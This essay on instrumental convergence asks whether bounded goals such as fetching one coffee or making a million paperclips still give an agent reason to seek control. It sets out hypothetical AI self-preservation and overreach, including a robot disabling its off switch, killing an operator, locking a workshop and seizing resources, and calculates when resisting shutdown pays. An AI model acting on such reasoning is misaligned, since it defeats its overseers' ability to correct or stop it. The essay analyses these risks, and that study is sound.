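# Instrumental convergence and bounded goals: whether an agent with a limited objective would still seek control of its environment

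## The claim, and the question that limited goals raise

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that sells shoes would both make no further progress if someone switched them off, and both can usually do better with more money and computing power. Researchers have argued over the claim since 2008, mainly because of what it would imply for artificial intelligence. If nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to stay in operation and gather resources, its builders cannot make it safe just by choosing a goal that sounds harmless.

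The standard examples tend to involve goals with no natural end, such as winning as many games of chess as possible. But most tasks people assign do end, such as fetching a cup of coffee or delivering a parcel by noon. It is much less obvious that such limited tasks give an agent a reason to take control of anything.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on an objective. People, companies and some computer programs are all agents. The *objective* is the rule by which the agent ranks outcomes, and theorists write it either as a utility to maximise or as a cost to minimise. Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its objective ranks that thing highly, and doesn't imply that the machine has feelings.

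Take a woman who has to get to her brother's wedding in another city. Being there is her *final goal*, the thing she wants for its own sake. A ticket is an *instrumental goal*, which she wants only because it gets her there. Suppose the train arrives on time with probability 0.90 and the coach with probability 0.80, and suppose she gives a utility of 1 to arriving on time and 0 to missing the ceremony. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

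$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

The train gives her a 0.90 chance of arriving on time and the coach 0.80, so she takes the train. If she also carries taxi money, and a taxi would get her there on time in half of the cases where the train fails, her chance rises to 0.95. Her goal is the same, but she has more *control*, meaning the ability to change which outcomes happen or how likely they are. Much of the literature calls this power. The taxi money would have helped just as well if she were going to a job interview or a football match, which makes it a small example of instrumental convergence.

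An agent can seek something as a means to its goal without wanting it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, uses air travel to warn against confusing the two. Nearly all passengers on a plane bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, not because they have a separate urge to buy tickets. A machine could likewise resist shutdown without a built-in survival instinct if it expected shutdown to leave its goal unmet.

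### Where the claim comes from

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the first well-known case in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. When he presented it that March, he used a chess-playing robot as his example (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). A robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so any action that allows this ranks very low by the robot's own objective. Better algorithms would improve every later game. More space, time, energy and matter would also help, and the objective gives no weight to whoever held them before. He called these tendencies to avoid shutdown, improve oneself and acquire resources "drives", meaning that they will be present unless a designer counteracts them.

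Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that a chess robot has reason to stop its operator permanently if it believes he will keep trying to unplug it. Its only objective is to win as many games as possible, so killing him does not count against that objective. There is always another game to play, so more time and resources are always useful. Omohundro thought the logic extended to almost any simple goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) allowed exceptions for what he called "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought these irrelevant to most real systems. A goal that a robot can finish is neither perverse nor endless, and we can infer little about it from his chess example.

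The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and its usual wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that certain things, once an agent has them, make it more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds across many different final goals and many different circumstances. He concluded that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list and Omohundro's overlap heavily:

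- Staying in operation. An agent that still exists later can act later to make its goal more likely. It can have this reason even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.
- Keeping its present goal. If someone altered the chess robot to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, so by its present objective the alteration is a loss.
- Gaining resources. Matter, energy, money and computing time are useful for most projects, and an agent can also spend them on backups and defences.
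- Improving its abilities. Better reasoning, better information and more efficient algorithms all raise the chance of success. Bostrom lists better technology as a separate item.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of these goals fall under the heading of power. An agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources, information and intelligence each add to what an agent can bring about. We can therefore ask about control in general instead of considering each goal separately.

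Bostrom attached conditions to his claims that matter a good deal for limited goals. His argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal "that extends some way into the future". His strongest case for self-improvement concerns an agent whose goals are "fairly unbounded" and which could become the first superintelligence. Where abilities take resources to maintain, he expects that an agent may prefer to have less of them. He cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which is of little use once it stops moving. But in a footnote he describes an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips and might still go on acquiring resources.

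How many goals have to favour a means before it counts as convergent? Arbital's article gives a semi-formal answer. Write $\pi$ for a policy, a complete plan of what to do in each situation, and $U$ for a utility function. An agent with that utility function picks the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi_U=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi]$$

Suppose some policies have a feature $X$, such as gathering resources, and the rest lack it. The feature is convergent if the best policy has it for a large majority of the goals that can be stated compactly. The article uses a threshold of 90 per cent, which it describes as arbitrary. Tarsney's informal version has a lower threshold. It requires that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question.

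Either way, the claim is about most goals, so it doesn't establish what follows from a particular one. Arbital gives the example of someone who treasures a particular oak tree. They will not cut it down for wood, even though doing so would serve most other goals they might have had. "Fetch one coffee" could also be an exception, and finding out requires examining that goal and the situation of the agent that has it.

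### Would help, would pursue, would pursue at any price

Bostrom's wording runs from what would be useful to what agents will do, and the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the speed of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims, which can be put here in terms of control:

1. Control would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. (Thorstad calls this Goal Realization.)
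2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue control. (Goal Pursuit.)
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.)

Thorstad, for example, has no doubt that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people want a salary, far fewer would hurt others for a fortune, and hardly anyone is trying to rule the world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same objection about self-preservation. Staying in operation might serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting the preferences of the people who want to switch it off. What the agent does then depends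 on all of its goals and how much weight it gives each one.

A second reason an agent might not pursue something that would help is that a better option may be available. This applies even to an agent with a single goal. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. For an agent to pursue control, control has to be better than the alternatives, including doing the job without it.

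Making a goal smaller affects these two gaps differently. A robot whose objective contains only coffee has a very *narrow* goal, and narrowness makes matters worse because it removes the competing values that keep Thorstad out of the bank. A goal can also be *bounded*, for example to one cup, or to coffee within the next ten minutes. Bounds look more promising. If the robot will almost certainly succeed anyway, extra control would add little, and "just get on with it" may well be the better plan. People who call a goal limited often mean that it is both narrow and bounded, as the coffee robot's goal is.

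So limiting the goal mainly affects whether control would help the agent and whether the agent would pursue it. Concluding that the result would be catastrophic requires further premises about how capable the agent is and how much control it would have reason to take, since a bounded goal might justify no more than locking the kitchen door.

Philosophers disagree about instrumental convergence even for unlimited goals. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think seeking power is one of them. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a precise sense, but that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. This limits the result's predictive value, though he thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Both Tarsney and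 the sources he discusses mostly assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and Thorstad notes that real AI systems may not fit that model.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had been using a deliberately modest example for some years. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Slides from one of his workshop talks, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) put online, summarize the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

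The example's best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Facebook in 2019. That September, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where a commenter objected that survival and power are useful for almost any ultimate goal, even without an instinct for them.

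Russell contributed a toy model, a Markov decision process, which describes a problem mathematically in terms of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best policy includes pressing the button. He had put in no hatred, lust for power or survival instinct, and he regarded the result as a simple mathematical observation.

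Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun what he thought of this. LeCun first replied that the robot's instinct for self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that you can turn it off after that.

LeCun also replied that designers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, that they could add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved, and that they could build a second machine to stop the first. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in the model he had defined. The debate then turned to whether engineers can be trusted to write good objectives, which is a serious but separate question. Better safeguards change the robot's objective or its surroundings. Only LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee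 addresses the task on its own and the fact that it ends.

On that point, Russell and LeCun were partly discussing different moments. Russell's robot presses the button before the coffee arrives, when a shutdown would still ruin the job, whereas LeCun was describing the robot after delivery. LeCun could be right that the reason for self-preservation expires, and Russell could still be right that it leads to harm before then. Delivery may not always remove that reason, since coffee can spill and a robot can be wrong about having delivered it. Russell's model also assumes a button that works and that, as he described it, the agent can press without penalty, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

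Neither of them gave enough detail to settle the argument. The answer depends on what kind of limit the goal has, such as a single cup, a deadline or a cap on effort. It may also depend on whether the robot is maximising or minimising, since "fetch the coffee in as little time as possible" could lead to different behaviour from "make it as likely as possible that the coffee arrives". Finally, it depends on what the robot believes about the world, particularly about who might switch it off and what would happen if it tried to stop them.

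## Five ways an objective can be bounded

"One coffee", "by noon" and "with no more than an hour's work" each limit a different aspect of a goal. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, slides adapted from a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, defined a task as a "goal bounded in space, time, fulfillability, and effort required to fulfill". By fulfillability he meant that at some point the agent has done enough. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task in almost the same way, as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort.

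People who call a goal bounded often mean that its utility has a highest and a lowest possible value. This fifth kind of limit sounds the most mathematical, but it restrains an agent the least.

### The definitions

An outcome here is a whole history of the world, covering what happens in every place at every time. The agent's objective gives each history $h$ a utility $U(h)$.

- Range. There are two numbers $m$ and $M$ such that $m\le U(h)\le M$ for every history.
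- Target. Some achievable histories already have the highest utility there is, so nothing beyond them counts as an improvement. If the goal is ten paperclips, an eleventh adds nothing.
- Duration. There is a time $T$ such that any two histories that match up to $T$ have the same utility. Whatever happens later makes no difference.
- Region. There is a part of the world $R$ such that any two histories that match inside $R$ have the same utility. Whatever happens elsewhere makes no difference.
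- Effort. There is an amount of effort $E$ such that some plan that uses no more than $E$ has at least as high an expected utility as every other plan.

It is easy to confuse a limited range with a target. Suppose $x$ is the number of paperclips and the utility is $x/(1+x)$. Ten paperclips give about 0.909, a hundred give about 0.990 and ten thousand give about 0.9999. The utility stays below 1 for ever, so its range is limited, but one more paperclip is always an improvement and there is no target. The reverse can happen too. A machine that loses one point for every paperclip above or below ten has a target of exactly ten, while its utility can fall without limit. (Costs with a floor at zero often have this shape.)

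Limiting an objective's duration or region restricts which facts count toward the objective, but not when or where the agent may act. A broom whose utility depends on one cauldron can still fetch water from anywhere. In the Stanford talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky imagined a robot with galactic-scale technology pouring enormous volumes of water onto a single cauldron to make it very slightly more likely to be full.

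These two limits can even make an agent more careless. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares quotes a warning from Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. Shrinking the region or duration an objective covers increases the number of variables it leaves out. The agent then has fewer things to control for their own sake, but also fewer things whose damage would count against its objective.

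The limit on effort differs from the other four because it concerns plans. We can check the others by looking at the utility function, but this one also depends on what the agent can do and what it believes. A designer can impose it with a cap, so that the objective ranks every plan that takes more effort than $E$ last, or with a penalty. If the broom loses 0.001 of utility for each bucket of water, it stops when another bucket would raise the chance of success by less than that. Both methods have to count the work of any helpers. In the Disney cartoon that inspired the broom example, more and more brooms join in, which Yudkowsky explained by noting that extra agents make a full cauldron a little more likely.

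### When a limit on range makes a difference

Suppose a machine can make either 10 paperclips or 10,000, each with certainty. If its utility is the number of paperclips, $x$, it compares 10 with 10,000 and makes 10,000. If its utility is $x/(1+x)$, which is bounded, it compares about 0.909 with about 0.9999 and still makes 10,000. The same holds for any strictly increasing function $f$, because $f(U(a))>f(U(b))$ exactly when $U(a)>U(b)$. So when the result of every action is certain, rescaling an unbounded utility in this way to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't change what the agent does.

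Risk changes this, because the agent then averages utilities, and the average depends on the distances between them as well as their order. Let the machine choose between 10 paperclips for certain and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000, with none at all if the gamble fails:

$$
\begin{aligned}
U=x:&\qquad 10 \;<\; 0.01\times 10{,}000=100\\[4pt]
U=\frac{x}{1+x}:&\qquad \frac{10}{11}\approx 0.91 \;>\; 0.01\times\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx 0.01
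\end{aligned}
$$

The machine with utility $x$ gambles, because it accepts any chance of success better than 0.1 per cent. The machine with utility $x/(1+x)$ keeps its ten paperclips, because it would need a chance of about 91 per cent. A rescaling is guaranteed to leave every risky choice unchanged only if it multiplies all utilities by the same positive number and adds a constant.

The cautious machine's attitude to risk is common among people. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky asked his audience to choose between a guaranteed \$1 million and a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million. Most people take the million, although the gamble pays \$4.5 million on average. He pointed out that the value someone puts on money doesn't have to grow in proportion to the amount.

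Now suppose the gamble is an attempt to seize a steel mill, which would bring in 10,000 paperclips if it worked and leave the machine with nothing if it failed. If the chance of success is 1 in 100, the machine with utility $x/(1+x)$ leaves the mill alone. This makes the machine safer, but only because the attempt is risky. If the machine were certain to succeed and lost nothing by trying, it would seize the mill, since a utility of 0.9999 is still more than 0.909.

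Whether the machine gambles also depends on the shape of the utility curve, which the bound does not fix. Suppose utility is 1 for at least 10,000 paperclips and 0 for anything less. The machine then prefers a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 paperclips to the certainty of a smaller number, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.01 and the certain outcome has a utility of 0. Or suppose the world has only enough metal for 10,000 paperclips. Then the utility $x/10{,}000$, where $x$ is the number of paperclips, also lies between 0 and 1, and it leads to exactly the same choices as $x$.

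More generally, Tarsney observes that if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, some outcome has the highest utility and some outcome the lowest, so the range is already limited and can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing any choice. He assumes finitely many outcomes throughout, and proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to pick the option that gives it more control, meaning that it could bring about everything the other option allows and something else besides. Every goal covered by that proof has a limited range, so a bound on range can't by itself remove the reason for control. For example, taxi money still helped the woman on her way to the wedding, even though her utility could only be 0 or 1.

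### Paperclips, cauldrons and strawberries

The definitions give the following verdicts on some well-known examples.

| Objective | Range | Target | Duration | Region | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Only if the possible number is finite | No | No | No | No |
| Make exactly one million paperclips | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The cauldron is full at noon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
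| The cauldron stays full | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Put two identical strawberries on a plate and do nothing else | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The objective "exactly one million paperclips" is bounded in range and target if its utility is 1 for a million paperclips and 0 for any other quantity. But it specifies no date or place, and it is ambiguous about which paperclips count. If only those the agent makes count, other people's paperclips are irrelevant. If all existing paperclips count, every stationery manufacturer on Earth is a threat to the goal, and the agent has reason to destroy the surplus. Adding "in this workshop, by midnight" would supply a region and a duration.

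The word "exactly" also matters. A machine told to make *at least* a million items can make a few thousand extra in case it has miscounted. A machine told to make exactly a million would fail if it made extras, so it has to count accurately. Neither target specifies how much work is enough, since the machine could always count again.

The cauldron comes from the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" sequence in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the workshop. Soares gave the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and attributed the flood to two faults. The first is that the broom's utility function leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Soares wrote a mock utility function for Mickey that also includes −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone dies and +0.2 if the result is funny. The broom's function has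 none of these terms, so its goal is narrow as well as bounded. The second fault is that the broom maximises its expected utility, so it prefers a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9 per cent chance.

Arbital's harder version of the example adds limits. Mickey now wants the cauldron filled by 1pm, and 90 per cent full is good enough. The goal concerns one cauldron and only events before 1pm, and no outcome is better than "full enough". The objective is limited in range, target, duration and region, but not in effort, even though filling a cauldron takes only so many buckets. The broom's camera or memory might be faulty, so it is never quite certain that it has succeeded, and another bucket always makes success slightly more likely. An objective can therefore have the other four limits in full and still leave effort unlimited.

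The deadline also doesn't prevent lasting harm. Arbital notes that the broom could destroy the world after 1pm without breaking any rule. Its utility function neither rewards nor penalizes doing so, and the same is true of any lasting damage the broom does in the morning to fill the cauldron on time.

Removing the deadline has a large effect, and one that is easy to miss. "The cauldron is full at noon" and "the cauldron stays full" both have utilities of 0 and 1, and they concern the same cauldron and the same level of water. Suppose the cauldron is already full, noon is a day away, and on any given day there is a 1 per cent chance that it leaks or somebody empties it. Suppose also that by locking the workshop and keeping everyone out, the broom could cut the daily risk to 0.01 per cent. If only tomorrow noon counts, the lock raises the chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent,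 a gain of about one percentage point. If the cauldron has to stay full for a year, the figures are very different:

$$
0.99^{365}\approx 0.03,\qquad 0.9999^{365}\approx 0.96
$$

The same lock now raises the chance of success by more than 90 percentage points. With no end date, even the smaller risk would eventually make the broom fail, and it would have a chance of success only if its measures kept driving the risk down. A broom with the noon goal might not bother with the lock if it took a lot of resources or was risky. A broom that has to keep the cauldron full would mostly need to control the workshop. The two goals still look nearly identical if we compare only their utility values.

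The strawberry problem, which Yudkowsky has used for years, is much harder than filling a cauldron. The agent must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not necessarily of molecules, and then do nothing else. The goal is bounded in both range and target, since a third strawberry earns nothing. But nobody has the technology to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the agent would have to invent it, which could take laboratories, energy and a lot of computing power. A goal with a small target can therefore take a great deal of control to achieve. An effort cap would have to allow enough effort for the research, or the agent would have to be able to report that the task is impossible within its budget.

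By the definition above, "do nothing else" removes the limit on the region. The utility now depends on the plate and on everything else, because a change anywhere could count as a failure. Yudkowsky's Stanford talk shows how hard it is to state such a condition. One could penalize the agent for each thing in its model of the world that its actions disturb. But once the agent learns about gravity, it finds that moving any particle disturbs every other particle within reach, so all actions look equally bad. One could instead penalize the agent for how far the world departs from what would have happened if it had done nothing. An agent that cured cancer under that rule would have reason to make sure the patients died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

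A more practical version would require the agent to work inside a sealed building stocked with equipment. This limits where the agent may act, which limiting what counts toward its objective cannot do. It also depends on the walls, or on a rule against leaving that the agent cannot get around. Soares's own version requires less biology, since it asks only for a strawberry on a plate with no catastrophic side effects. He told his audience at Google that he could not build a smarter-than-human system to do even this safely, however large a computer they gave him.

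### Broad goals, narrow goals and ordinary jobs

Online discussions of AI risk often divide goals into broad and narrow, where "narrow" usually refers to a goal's scope, not to how few things the agent cares about. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines broadly-scoped goals as those that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. A goal that applies to long timeframes lacks a limit on duration, and one that applies to large scales lacks a limit on region. The other two criteria concern the tasks and situations in which the agent keeps applying its goal, and have no direct counterpart among the five limits.

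Like LeCun, Ngo and colleagues think the coffee robot's reason to survive ends when the errand is done. They focus on broad goals because these would give an agent reasons to seek control for much longer and on a much larger scale. This is a fair reason to expect the danger to grow as goals become broader.

Most ordinary jobs are limited in several ways at once. A courier has one parcel to deliver to one address by noon, for a fixed wage, and the customer will not pay extra for a second delivery of the same parcel. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, said that projects in general have a fixed amount of time and money, and that the result has to be good enough for the customers. On this view, a single goal pursued without limit is a poor model of anything people would build or pay for.

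The limits also support one another. The post notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make it less worthwhile to invest in infrastructure or greater intelligence than to pursue the goal directly. A robot with ten minutes to deliver a cup of coffee gains nothing from a factory that takes a year to build. Neither a limit on range nor a target of one cup would rule out the factory on its own. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, an article from a series on designing friendly AI, recommends combining a finite budget of some resource, such as time, with a test that always lets the computer determine whether its solution is good enough. This combination suits a puzzle, where a program can check the answer, better than the task of filling a cauldron that a broom can see only through a camera.

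Another commenter on the reading group's post proposed giving a paperclip machine a limited number of computing cycles, a fixed area to work in, a cap on energy and permission to stop when it was between 89 and 95 per cent certain of success. The commenter added that Bostrom considers very similar suggestions at length and still thinks such a machine would be extremely difficult to constrain. The proposal directly limits effort, which most of the standard examples don't do.

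According to Arbital, an agent might acquire only the minimum resources for its job if it had a penalty for side effects and if bounded space, time and effort were enough to satisfy its goals. But most utility functions that can be written in a simple language would lack at least one of those properties, so engineers would have to build them in. They would also have to check more than the top-level goal. Soares warned that a system with a well-limited task may contain subprocesses that maximise something open-ended, such as how efficiently it uses memory.

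When a system learns its goals in training, the limits on the job can also differ from the limits on the objective. The courier's deadline restrains a machine only if the machine's objective includes it. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions because these are simpler to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It then followed them in French as well, so it had not learned the restriction to English. This example does not show whether a system would drop a deadline as readily as a restriction on language.

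## Why a task that can be finished may still give reason for control

A broom that has to fill one cauldron by 1pm may go on carrying water until the deadline, because it is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. The main argument for expecting an agent with a limited task to seek control starts from that small doubt. It has four premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever makes success most probable.
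2. By the agent's own estimate, that probability is always below one.
3. More control over its surroundings would raise the probability.
4. The control costs the agent less than it gains.

An agent that meets all four conditions takes the control. None of them mentions how big the goal is, so the argument covers a single cup of coffee as well as an endless series of chess games. But a goal with a target does limit how much control can be worth. Give success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and let $p$ be the probability of success if the agent simply gets on with the job. No probability can exceed 1, so

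$$\text{gain from control}\;\le\;1-p$$

If a robot already has a 99 per cent chance of delivering the coffee, taking control of the world would raise that chance by at most one percentage point. There is no such limit for a robot that aims to play as many games of chess as possible, since more resources could always let it play more.

### Whether the agent maximises, and whether it can be certain

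The argument also applies to agents that maximise imperfectly. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Soares gave the broom a program that searches the available actions for a while and then picks one with a relatively high expected score. He called this "sorta-argmax", because the broom may not have time to evaluate everything it could do. This broom will still carry extra water if it notices that doing so helps and it has resources to spare. An agent that accepts any result above a fixed standard might stop much sooner, and the argument doesn't cover it.

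Other goals can also keep an agent from seeking control, as Thorstad objects, and with a bounded task the competing goal may not need much weight. Suppose a robot gains 1 unit of utility from getting the coffee and loses 0.02 whenever it overrides a person. If disabling its off switch would raise the chance of coffee by only 0.01, it leaves the switch alone, even though it values the coffee fifty times as much as its owner's wishes. By contrast, a chess robot that could gain a thousand games by overriding someone would hold back only if it valued that person's wishes more than a thousand games. A competing goal helps only if the designers managed to give it to the robot.

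The premise about certainty depends on the agent's world model. In Russell's toy model, a Markov decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in, so once it has delivered the coffee, it knows it has succeeded. A robot in a real kitchen relies on cameras and memory. If it revises its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, it can become certain of success only through evidence that would have been impossible had it failed. A picture of a full cauldron can't make it certain, because a broken camera could produce the same picture. So the premise is plausible for agents that act in the physical world, though engineers could build a system whose model treats a sensor reading as the truth. That system would stop once its sensor reported success, even if the reading was wrong.

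### Before the coffee arrives

Suppose the robot is certain to deliver the coffee unless someone switches it off on the way, and there is a 1 per cent chance of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, argues that the goal itself makes the shutdown a setback. If an agent must keep running for some time to achieve a goal, shutting it down sooner reduces how far it achieves that goal. This follows logically, whatever most other goals would favour. The paper needs a separate premise to establish that the agent counts the setback as a loss.

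The robot can leave the switch alone or try to disable it. Let $r$ be the probability that the attempt fails, and assume for now that a failed attempt ends the errand, because the owner notices and switches the robot off.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Leave the switch alone:}&\qquad 0.99\\
\text{Disable it, at no cost and with no risk:}&\qquad 1.00\\
\text{Try to disable it, with probability } r \text{ of failing:}&\qquad 1-r
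\end{aligned}
$$

If disabling the switch has no downside and is certain to work, the robot does it to raise its chance of fetching the coffee by one percentage point. If the attempt can fail, it improves the robot's chances only when $1-r$ is greater than 0.99, so $r$ must be below 1 per cent. A robot that would fail one time in fifty is more likely to fetch the coffee if it leaves the switch alone.

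The threshold equals the chance of shutdown. If the owner interrupted one errand in five, the robot would have reason to try even if it expected to fail 19 per cent of the time. The threshold also depends on what the robot expects to happen after a failure. If the owner would switch it off after only half of its failed attempts, the robot could accept a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. If failed attempts would go unnoticed, leaving the original 1 per cent risk unchanged, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

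The robot could also ask its owner to leave it on for five minutes. Suppose asking cuts the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The robot's chance of success is then 0.998, and disabling the switch is better only if $r$ is below 0.2 per cent. Disabling the switch should be compared with the best harmless plan available, and that plan is better when the owner is easy to talk to.

Russell was therefore right that a short, finite errand can give an agent a reason to disable its off switch. But the reason is worth 0.01 in this example, and a small risk cancels it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires has a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance. Disabling a switch is such a choice only if the method is reliable, since an unreliable method replaces one risk with another.

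### After the millionth paperclip

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how an agent could have reason to keep acting after it seems to have finished its task. He considered a machine that has made and counted exactly one million paperclips, as instructed. It may have hallucinated the paperclips, or its memories of making them may be false. As long as it gives this some probability, it may expect to do better by continuing than by stopping. An agent's *residual doubt* is the probability that its task has not really been done or will be undone.

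A check doesn't add a paperclip to the box. It raises the expected utility only because the machine might find a mistake and correct it, for example by replacing a missing paperclip. Suppose the machine has a residual doubt of 1 per cent after its first count, and that each check finds and repairs 90 per cent of the errors that remain. The first check then gains 0.009, the next 0.0009, and so on. Suppose also that each check costs 0.00001 of utility:

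| Check | Doubt before | Gain | Doubt after | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.00899 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.00089 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 0.000001 | −0.000001 |

Every check gains something, so a machine that can check without penalty never has a reason to stop. With the penalty, it stops after three checks. Even if it checked forever, the total gain would be only 0.01, the doubt it started with.

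Reducing the value lost on each check has less effect than one might expect. If that loss were a billionth of the task's value, ten thousand times less than before, the machine would stop after seven checks instead of three. Making the checks less effective matters more. If each one repaired only 10 per cent of the remaining errors, the machine would carry out 44 checks at the original loss of 0.00001 per check. Even then, the stocktaking would be rather overcautious but far from catastrophic.

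The table assumes, however, that each check is as good as the last, and Bostrom's examples include doubts about the machine's own camera and memory. Suppose that 0.001 of the original 0.01 comes from the possibility that the camera is faulty and makes the same mistake every time. Then recounting with that camera can bring the doubt close to 0.001 but no lower. To reduce it further, the machine has to acquire things, such as a second camera, preferably from a different manufacturer, and perhaps another computer to check the memory of the first. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", which *Superintelligence 12* describes as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense. The same reasoning applies to the post's version with only ten paperclips.

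### LeCun's reply

LeCun replied to the coffee robot argument that the robot's instinct for self-preservation would disappear once it had brought the coffee. Whether he was right depends on when the objective closes, meaning when later events can no longer change the robot's utility.

If the objective is "the coffee is on her desk at 10am", it closes at ten. At five past ten, the robot can do nothing to make the statement truer or falser. It may still be unsure whether it succeeded, but a check could not lead to a repair that counted, so it has no reason to make one. It also has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. LeCun's reply holds completely here. (The robot has no reason to help with its own shutdown either. It is indifferent, and its behaviour then depends on how its designers told it to choose between equally good options.)

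If the objective is complete once the robot delivers the coffee, whenever that is, the reply is nearly right. The robot believes it has delivered the coffee, but it might have left it on the wrong desk, in which case its job is unfinished. If it puts the probability of this at 1 per cent, staying in operation can be worth at most 0.01 to it, compared with about 0.99 before it set out. Its reason for self-preservation is now about a hundred times weaker, and it weakens further if the robot checks the name on the desk.

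The reply fails when the result has to last. If the coffee must stay hot and unspilled until a meeting ends, the robot's work includes guarding the cup. If the cauldron must stay full with no end date, the job is never over, and a working robot may contribute almost as much to the objective on the thousandth day as on the first. LeCun's remark about what happens "once the robot has brought you coffee" therefore doesn't apply to such a goal.

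A deadline for the task also fails when the objective rewards certainty itself. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how to write "there are a million paperclips" in code and instead makes the machine maximise its confidence that there are a million. The two objectives sound alike in English, but the machine can keep raising its confidence by checking the paperclips after there is nothing left to repair. A deadline for making the paperclips wouldn't end this checking unless the engineer also set a deadline for the confidence.

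LeCun was talking about fetching coffee, and his answer is close to correct for most errands of that kind. It is less reassuring about jobs such as keeping a network secure or a patient healthy, which people would also describe as limited.

### How costly control must be before the argument lapses

If $g$ is the amount by which control raises the probability of success and $k$ is its cost in the same units, the agent takes it only when

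$$g>k,\qquad\text{where } g\le 1-p.$$

The argument therefore no longer holds once the downside of control is greater than the agent's remaining chance of failure. That threshold is 0.01 for the coffee robot and 0.00001 for the paperclip machine after three checks in the table.

This condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Dismantling a city to recount some paperclips would cost people more than a hundred-thousandth of the value of the paperclips, but the machine's objective contains only paperclips, so the city counts as a cost only if losing it would make success less likely. Soares described the broom as having "extra resources lying around". If the broom has no other use for those resources, it loses nothing by spending them, and $k$ is zero however much water or electricity it uses.

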